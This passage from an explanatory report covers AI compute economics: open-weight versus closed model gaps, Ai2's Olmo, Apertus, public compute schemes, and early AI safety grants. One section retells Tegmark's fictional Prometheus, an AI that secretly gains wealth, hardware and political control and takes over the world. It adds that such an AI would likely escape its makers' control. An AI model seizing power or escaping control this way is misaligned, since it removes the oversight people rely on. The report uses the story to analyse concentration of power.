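Rent already pays the owner back for the chips over time, so adding their purchase price to the rent would count some of the cost twice. At $2 an hour, a $30,000 chip takes more than 20 months of constant use to earn back its price, while DeepSeek-V3's training lasted less than two months. An organisation that owns a cluster therefore has to raise far more than $5.6 million at the start and keep the chips in use after training ends.

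A university could in principle rent the same machines for one training run, but it would first need to know which design would work, and DeepSeek had learned this from earlier models. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was restrictions on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek showed that a firm outside the few that own most of the world's compute could build a strong model, but it was well funded and had skilled staff and thousands of Nvidia chips.

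### DeepSeek V4 and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The table compares V4-Pro with other models, using estimates from Epoch AI. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
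| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | Not given |

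V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but still less than half as much as GPT-4, which is three years older. At V3's chip speed and rental price, V4-Pro's final training run would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13 points more than V3 with only about a quarter more compute, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods, such as training the model to reason at length before answering.

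Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release, with less than a tenth of the estimated compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, but the difference in compute would still be large even if the estimate were far off. Catching up evidently takes much less compute than leading, partly because later developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of leading models.

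Z.ai, another Chinese company, publishes the GLM models. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. It said that hardly anyone had used R1, the DeepSeek model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

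Alibaba and the French company Mistral also publish weights, though Alibaba does so selectively. Epoch AI lists two of Alibaba's stronger Qwen models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a paid service. Mistral was among the leading open developers in 2024, when its Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2, almost as high as one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4.

### How far open models trail closed ones

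The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score so far and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The best closed models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind them at release.

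Epoch AI's main estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four months on average. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This is generous to open models. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months and the difference at about 7 points, so the gap has not been closing.

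*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a separate calculation with a different index, which gave a fairly similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier.

The real gap is probably larger than four months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving results on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index cannot include a model that outsiders haven't tested. An average across many skills can also hide large differences between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

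The estimate also depends on individual companies' decisions. Muse Spark scored 155.1 when Meta launched it as a closed model in April. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released two weeks later, scored 159.4, or 7.8 points more than Kimi K2.6 but only 4.2 more than Muse Spark. If Meta had published the weights at launch, it would have cut the 7.8-point gap nearly in half without anyone training a better model.

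A four-month lead can be commercially important. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", because customers want the best model available. Companies that need only what models could do last winter can choose between several free ones, but the customers who pay the highest prices need today's abilities and have to buy them from a few developers.

### The dispute over "open"

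David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against treating such releases as a remedy for concentration in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that open models can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and adapt, but argue that outsiders still can't compete on equal terms because a few companies control the computing, data and labour needed to build and run AI at scale. Those companies also often made the free software used to build models, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, and can easily absorb what outsiders build with it into their own products.

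Muse Spark Open fits this description well. Users can get it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and run it on chips from Nvidia or AMD. DeepSeek fits the three researchers' description less well, because it built a competitive model outside the American technology industry and developed many of its own methods. But it also relied on Nvidia's chips, and its chief executive said the supply of those chips held it back.

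Releasing a model's weights may even increase what the owners of chips earn. In the earlier price example, customers paid $4 per million tokens, and half of that covered the cost of running the model, which is mostly chips and power. After the free release, running costs were $2 of every $2.20, or 91 per cent. The model's developer lost most of its margin, while the companies supplying the machines lost nothing and would gain if lower prices increased AI use. Chip supply is the most concentrated part of the industry, so a release can make the market for models more competitive while strengthening the few firms that supply the chips.

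A second dispute concerns the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative said in 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, and in October 2024 it published a definition for AI systems. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer does not have to publish all the data, since some may be private or under copyright. Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient, arguing that nobody can fully study a model without its data.

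Llama and BLOOM fail the definition because of their limits on use. Muse Glimmer's licence would pass, but The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that Meta has not published everything that went into the model. Fully open models such as OLMo come much closer to meeting it. But the definition covers only information and legal rights, which are part of what the three researchers say outsiders lack.

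### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent defence of open weights is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led it. The letter began with 25 signatories and had 235 by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). It appeared while the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) also reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X to oppose a possible ban.

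The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one provider. The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights, but maintain that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

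Most of them would gain from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out such machines. Perplexity and Replit build products on other companies' models, so cheaper models lower their costs. Meta and Mistral publish model weights, and Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy weeks later, distributes them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay the leading developers. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits that have long supported open software, though the Linux Foundation gets much of its money from technology companies.

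These interests don't make the argument wrong, and a ban would have had a clear effect on competition. In spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 11 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An American company that had to replace Chinese models with gpt-oss-120b would have faced a drop in capability larger than the gap between the best open and closed models. Muse Spark Open has since given such companies a much stronger American alternative, but only because Meta changed its mind.

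The letter is less convincing as a reply to Widder, Whittaker and West. Its signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared data sets and tools. Those requests make sense only if publishing weights leaves outsiders short of the resources the three researchers list, so the two sides agree more than their language suggests. Open weights let more organisations use a capable model, and at lower cost, but training the next one is still limited to those who can pay for it.

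That limits how long any single release can help. Nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded, but closed models keep improving. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best scores rose by about 1.1 points a month. If every company stopped publishing weights and that pace continued, the gap would grow from 8 points to about 21 in a year, as large as the difference between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released two years later.

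## OLMo, Apertus and publicly funded computing

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, tries to make sure that people outside the large companies can still train language models. It builds its OLMo models in public and releases everything that goes into them. Swiss universities have built a model called Apertus with similar aims. American and European public bodies are also paying for computers that researchers could use to train more models.

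### How far universities have fallen behind

Universities used to build most of the largest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81 per cent.

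Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported an even higher share in a 2023 article in *Science*, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. They found that companies' share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They looked only at these models, where companies' advantage is greatest, which probably explains most of the difference. They also found that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to companies in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

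Most company researchers don't have enormous machines either. Besiroglu and colleagues collected hardware details from 2,333 papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Groups with a company member used hardware about five times as powerful on average as academic groups did, but only around 30 per cent of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Universities also lacked engineers who could run large clusters, and many academics work on questions that need little computing. Academics' falling share of large models therefore doesn't directly measure how much research has been lost.

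Academics responded partly by studying models that companies gave away. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This works well as long as companies keep publishing models, but they decide which ones everyone else can study.

The public share of the computing power in AI supercomputers fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Companies held 80 per cent, and the remaining machines had mixed ownership or a large government subsidy. Public computing power could still have grown over that period. If the total had grown tenfold, the public part would have reached two and a half times its 2019 level. Public bodies can also rent private machines, though they pay the market price.

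### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, released the first OLMo model in early 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation of models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published their weights, all the training data, the code, the logs and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 reported that the versions trained to follow instructions were competitive with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

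Ai2 released Olmo 3 (earlier versions were spelled "OLMo") in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It trained the base model first on a large body of general text, then on a smaller selection of better text, and then on long documents. It then made separate versions of the base model for conversation and for step-by-step reasoning. In its paper *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls the whole sequence the "model flow", and it offers each stage for download.

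If a model reliably gets a medical fact wrong, a researcher using an ordinary open-weight model can measure the error and perhaps correct it. With Olmo, she can also search the training text for the false claim, find the checkpoint where the error first appeared, and resume training from an earlier checkpoint with the offending documents removed. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, used Olmo to study how the frequency of names in training data makes a model treat equivalent facts differently, which required access to that data.

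The most demanding test of a model's openness is whether someone else can repeat its training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) at Google repeated the first two stages from scratch, using Google's TPU chips instead of the GPUs that Ai2 had used, and matched Ai2's results on text the model had not seen. Google has a commercial interest in showing that its chips are a good substitute for Nvidia's, and the Ai2 team is listed among the contributors. Even so, nobody could attempt this with Llama or DeepSeek-V3, because their training data is unpublished. Repeating the training still requires the chips, so organizations that already have them can most easily take advantage of full openness.

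### How good Olmo is

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as the strongest fully open model of its kind, though there are few such models. Ai2 claims only to have narrowed the gap with the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B, while using about a sixth as many training tokens.

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens therefore imply about 6 trillion for Olmo 3. By the rule of thumb, training the larger base model took about

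6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times the compute used for BLOOM, but an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and less than a fiftieth of its estimate for GPT-5. Between 2022 and 2025, the leading companies' compute lead over these projects grew much more than the projects' lead over BLOOM.

Some improvements are still cheap. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 by continuing the reasoning model's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. This took 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $226,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The model gained more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

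Nathan Lambert, who helped lead this later training at Ai2, gives a less flattering account than the launch posts. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that Olmo was "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of the same size. He says Ai2 reacted too slowly to reasoning models and released Olmo 3 several months late. He thinks published methods for the later stages of training are as far behind companies' private methods as they have ever been, and are falling further behind. His assessment deserves more weight than most because he left on good terms and still advocates open models.

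### The $152 million award and the departures

In August 2025 Ai2 won $152 million for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia (Ai2 2025; NSF). The money also supports teams at four universities, in Washington state, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. The $152 million has to last five years, while Anthropic spent that amount on compute and infrastructure about every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

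The new computing cluster, built from Nvidia's B300 systems, began operating in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that openness makes each hour on it more valuable, because in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Suppose that a model costs $10 million, of which $8.2 million is exploration, and that five groups each want to build a similar one. Working in secret, they would spend $50 million. If the first group published everything and the others could skip the exploration, the total would be

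$8.2 million + 5 × $1.8 million = $17.2 million

Actual savings would be smaller, because the groups would have different aims and want to try their own ideas. But the savings don't depend on the first group's model being the best in the world, which makes them a good argument for an institute that can't afford to build the best one.

Ai2 had meanwhile lost many of the people who knew how to use such a machine. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on larger models than a non-profit could afford. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that the cost of open research at extreme scale was "extraordinary" and that the board had to ask whether donations were best spent trying to keep pace. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff, including Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team, had joined Microsoft. Four of them, Dirk Groeneveld, Kyle Lo, Jake Poznanski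 and Luca Soldaini, co-wrote the Olmo 3 report.

Ai2's main donor, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions, had also stopped giving it an overall annual budget and begun to fund individual proposals. According to GeekWire's sources, this change contributed to the departures. The foundation's entire endowment would cover about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

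Ai2 has since released smaller models and better tools. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is a set of five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the first and longest stage of training takes about a day on eight B300 chips for the smallest model and a week on 128 chips for the largest. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that stage would cost less than $1,000 for the smallest and about $108,000 for the largest. The largest scores 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, almost the same as SmolLM3 3B (56.7), which was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

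Small models are useful to science if their results predict how larger ones behave. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the score of the fifth and largest to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for researchers with little computing power, but even the largest Olmicro model is tiny by commercial standards, and some abilities may appear only at much larger sizes.

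Ai2 is still working on large models. In October it published Olmo-core 3, software for training mixture-of-experts models. BigScience had ruled out that design for lack of such software. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, says that Ai2 designed the software to scale into the trillion-parameter range and is using it for the next generation of Olmo.

Marin, another fully open project, associated with Stanford University, has already tried a mixture-of-experts model at scale. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the weights and related values take up about 8.6 terabytes and need at least 44 Nvidia B200 chips just to hold them. But the model needs less computation per token than Olmo's 32-billion-parameter version,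 which uses all of its parameters for every token.

### Apertus

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, made Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also lists contributors from several other universities and from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. CSCS staff, who ran the public supercomputers, advised the project. BigScience, by contrast, had to apply for time on Jean Zay and lost access when the grant ended.

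The project includes lawyers because Apertus is meant to be "open and compliant" as well as multilingual. Anyone can check published training data for copied or private material, so a developer that publishes its data has a strong reason to settle legal questions first. Vinko Sabolčec, a member of the core team, also helped run the experiment described earlier, which suggests that respecting websites' opt-outs would have little effect on a small model's scores on general tests.

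Ai2 reports that its Olmo 3 base models beat both Apertus and Marin. But Ai2 is a competitor and ran the tests itself, and scores in programming, mathematics and reading comprehension measure little of Apertus' main purpose, which is to serve neglected languages. BLOOM showed how poorly a model can serve languages with little training text, and a Swiss public institution has reasons to work on that problem that an American company may not share. The fairest test of Apertus would be whether people who speak those languages find it more useful than the free models from Alibaba or Meta.

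### Shared computing in the United States

OMAI gives one organisation enough computing to train models and relies on it to share the results. A federal task force proposed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public research cloud with public data sets, which would instead share the computing among academics.

Suppose a public cluster divides 1,024 chips equally among 100 projects. Each project gets about 90,000 chip-hours a year, nearly enough to repeat the extra training behind Olmo 3.1. At that rate, repeating BLOOM's final run, which took 1.08 million chip-hours, would take 12 years. The committee that allocates the time can support many small studies or a few large models, but either choice will disappoint most applicants.

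Demand is likely to exceed supply in either case. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that academics' demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform had risen 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform had recently met only a fifth of it.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has 19 "AI factories", publicly supported computing centres for AI. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven much larger gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors.

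The scheme has two lots and two phases. The table combines the funding limits with the processor requirements given in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. These requirements are multiples of the number of advanced AI processors in Europe's most powerful AI factory.

| | First lot | Second lot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU funding per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
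| Additional EU funding, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Processors, phase one | 1 × | 2 × |
| Processors, phase two | 3 × | 4 × |

If every project received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion, and matching contributions from member states would bring the public total to €10 billion. Phase one accounts for €1 billion of the EU's share, which is presumably why Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, says that only about €1 billion is committed.

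The Commission wants companies of all sizes, universities and public authorities to have access to the sites. Consortia that may include companies, public bodies and investors will build them, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will buy computing time on them together with member states. Eighteen countries have signed up for this. Private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money and will want a return, so much of the remaining capacity will probably go to customers who can pay commercial prices. How much computing time a university gets will depend on how the public buyers divide their share.

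### Comparison with one private data centre

xAI's Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents, has around 300,000 H100-equivalents. If OMAI spent its entire $152 million on chips at an assumed $50,000 each, and each counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents, it would have about 7,600, or a fortieth as many. Its real cluster must be smaller, because the award also has to pay for people and electricity.

The gigafactories would be much larger. If Europe's most powerful AI factory has 25,000 processors (an assumed figure) and each new processor again counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a project in the second lot would end up with 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than Colossus 1. All seven projects together would have 1.5 million, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

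The sites will also open late, most of them probably in 2028. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, stopped taking bids on 12 November 2026 and expects to choose winners by early 2027. The sites have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating. If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will have grown more than a hundredfold between the announcement and the opening. The entire €30 billion is also less than three weeks of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

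### What public computing can and can't buy

Most of this money will end up with the same chip suppliers. OMAI's cluster uses Nvidia's chips, as BLOOM's did, and Nvidia may recover part of its contribution through the sale. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It hopes that steady demand will eventually encourage European chip designs, but that would take years and require manufacturers that Europe largely lacks. Public computing can reduce researchers' dependence on cloud companies, but for now it adds to the demand for Nvidia's chips.

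Publishing training methods may do more than building a new computing centre to reduce dependence on a single chip supplier. Google's engineers could move Olmo's training to a different chip because Ai2 had documented every step, and any other chip maker can now try the same with its own chips. A developer that keeps its method secret has to do that work alone, and will often stay with its current supplier.

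The case for public computing is strongest where companies have little reason to do the research. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend prioritising work to examine large models, make them safer, and build models for needs such as neglected tropical diseases and under-resourced languages. Ai2 says outsiders have used its open models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. A company might also have found such faults in its own model, but it could have chosen not to disclose them.

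Much of this research doesn't require a frontier model, which supports Hilf's doubts about trying to keep pace. A public model that trails the best free ones attracts few users, however much it cost to train. But funding only small models also has a weakness. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that academics without large models can't properly check industry's claims, since some useful abilities and some faults appear only in large models. Researchers can study many of these abilities and faults in the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Meta, but they can't study how the models acquired them.

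A reasonable aim would be to build a fully open model large enough to show most of the behaviour that matters, and to retrain it every year or so. Olmo 3 came fairly close to this with a small fraction of the leading companies' compute, but it also needed a skilled team, which left for Microsoft around the time the new machines arrived. Governments find it easier to announce a new computer than to commit to ten years of competitive salaries, but Canada has long had a programme that pays both the salaries and the research costs of leading academics. Without something similar, a public cluster could end up training engineers who then join the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

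## Tegmark's Life 3.0 and the first AI safety grants

Governments paid for the computers used to train BLOOM and Apertus, but in 2014 they gave almost nothing to AI safety research, so wealthy donors provided the first large grants. Tegmark (2017) describes how this happened in *Life 3.0*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. His book opens with a fictional account of a company whose AI takes over the world and ends with the true story of volunteers seeking money for safety research.

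### The Omega Team

In the story, the Omega Team, a small group inside a large company, secretly builds Prometheus, an AI whose main skill is programming other AI systems. The team gives it a copy of much of the web to learn from and switches it on one Friday morning. By nightfall Prometheus has redesigned itself several times and started earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The team rents computing power from Amazon and earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rent.

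Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day. This is a growth rate of

2^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent an hour

At that rate, if the team started with $20,000 on Friday evening, it would have about $1.3 million by Sunday evening. The team soon runs out of tasks and turns to animated films, which earn more than $100 million a day within three months. It builds its own data centres through shell companies. Within two years it has far better computer hardware than anyone else, which it uses only to upgrade Prometheus.

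The team then secretly acquires technology companies and trusted news channels around the world. It grooms politicians who cut taxes and public services, and an alliance of its companies provides the services instead. By the end of the version that Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, "our planet was run by a single power".

The Omega Team starts with a secret lead in software, which pays for everything else, and ends up with more compute, data and capital than anyone else. Real developers, by contrast, had to raise billions of dollars from investors before their products could pay for their computing, and competitors have often caught up within months. Secrecy would also be difficult. In the story, Amazon never notices what its customer is doing, but at least one real cloud company has closely tracked its AI partner's revenue.

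The story is therefore more useful as a picture of extreme concentration than as an account of how it would arise. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett describes the outcome as a world state run by the company that built Prometheus, but notes that Tegmark expects the computer to escape its makers' control sooner or later. The company would then lose its power.

### What Tegmark says about money

Tegmark discusses funding mainly in the book's epilogue, "The Tale of the FLI Team". In his account of the Puerto Rico conference, he recalls that safety research had so far received "essentially no support" from government funding agencies. FLI started in 2014 with a promise of up to $100,000 a year from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Google had just bought the AI company DeepMind for about $650 million.

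*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) offers an economic explanation for this imbalance. Once an AI technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement in performance can be worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment in research. Safety research benefits less from this cycle because much of its value goes to people who never pay for it.

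Tegmark proposes spending more on safety without cutting spending on AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he says that most of the billions going into AI research will make the technology more powerful, and that he wants to speed up safety research as well. He later became much more willing to support slowing AI development.

The epilogue also reprints the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI drew up with participants at a conference in California in January 2017. At least 90 per cent of those present supported each one. The second principle is that investments in AI should be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use. It sets no amount or ratio, so a company could claim to follow it while spending a thousandth of its budget on such research.

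Tegmark reports that Elon Musk, who funded the first grants, worried that a safety programme might create a false sense of security, allowing reckless researchers to press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark answered that a respected programme would bring many more AI researchers into safety research. Both effects are plausible, and more grants could increase both.

Tegmark's list of successes shows how hard it can be to tell safety money from other AI funding. Its largest item is the billion dollars that Musk and others committed when they launched OpenAI, then a non-profit "pursuing beneficial AI". OpenAI later became one of the leading commercial developers.

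### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which helped to organise it. Tegmark and his colleagues wanted AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start immediately. They barred journalists, whom Tegmark blamed for exaggerating disagreements.

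A week earlier Musk had offered $5 million over three years in an email, and in the next sentence suggested making it $10 million. He announced the gift at the conference on 4 January but left out the amount, because SpaceX did not want to distract from an important launch two days later. The amount became public on 15 January. By then, FLI had published an open letter calling for safety research, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed, including many leading AI researchers.

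FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. It limited the competition to researchers at universities and other non-profits, for projects of up to three years (Future of Life Institute, 2015). About 300 teams applied for roughly $100 million in total. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them, and on 1 July FLI announced that it planned to give them about $7 million.

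Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, contributed $1.186 million of the $7 million in grants, although Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, treats the full amount as part of Musk's gift. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a later total of $6.5 million, possibly because some awards ended up smaller than planned.

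### Four of the projects

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, received $342,727 to study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. Suppose a household robot sees someone choose tea on 16 mornings out of 20 and coffee on the other four. A common model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more:

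P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is how much more the person values tea, on an arbitrary scale. A probability of 0.8 gives d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The robot would be wrong if the person really preferred coffee but usually ran out of it, which is one reason that learning values from behaviour is difficult.

Russell went on to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded it $11 million over five years. Paul Christiano, who led another of the 2015 projects on learning human values, later helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's choices between two possible outputs. That method uses a similar formula and became important for making chatbots follow instructions, so safety research contributed to the industry's commercial success.

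Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a system can recognise that it doesn't understand a situation. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to call a fox one or the other, unless it can detect that the picture is unlike anything it has seen. Dietterich calls such cases "unknown unknowns" in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used the same phrase when it invited proposals for a $20 million safety programme in 2023. This shows that the topic had become respectable, but not that Dietterich's grant was the reason.

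AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, received only $49,310 from FLI. Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project became known for surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $365,000, more than seven times the FLI grant.

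Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon University aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. The American defence research agency DARPA later started a large programme on explainable AI. Open Philanthropy thinks interest in FLI's grants may have helped prompt it, but knows of no direct evidence.

### How much money was missing

Open Philanthropy's contribution is the best evidence that FLI had more good proposals than it could fund. Open Philanthropy's staff followed the competition closely, and Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now Anthropic's chief executive, sat on the review panel. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was then running Open Philanthropy jointly with Moskovitz's foundation, explained the decision in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). With only $6 million, FLI would have had to reject several promising proposals. The extra $1,186,000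 was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

By the panel's standard, the shortfall was about $1.2 million of the $7.2 million needed, or one-sixth. The much larger gap between the $100 million requested and the $7 million awarded reflects how much all applicants wanted, including those with weak proposals.

Even the smaller shortfall was partly a result of the rules. FLI was keeping the other $4 million of Musk's gift for later rounds, and his money was also limited to $2 million a year for three years. All the projects began at about the same time, so if FLI had given half of the first year's money to one-year projects, $1 million would have gone unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit, and its staff helped spread some short projects over more years so that Musk's money could pay for them.

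Other rules may have hidden some of the need for funding. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell suspects that the small budgets contributed to these withdrawals and to the lack of projects on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Many of the three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

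A funder is not a neutral judge of whether its own grant was necessary. FLI estimated for Open Philanthropy how many first-round proposals were high quality, but when the foundation's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. FLI was asking the foundation for money while advising it on how much good that money could do.

In addition, the people who judged that good projects lacked money often knew the people who needed it. GiveWell discloses that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Two proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Such connections are common in a small field, and the disclosure is unusually frank.

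### What the money achieved

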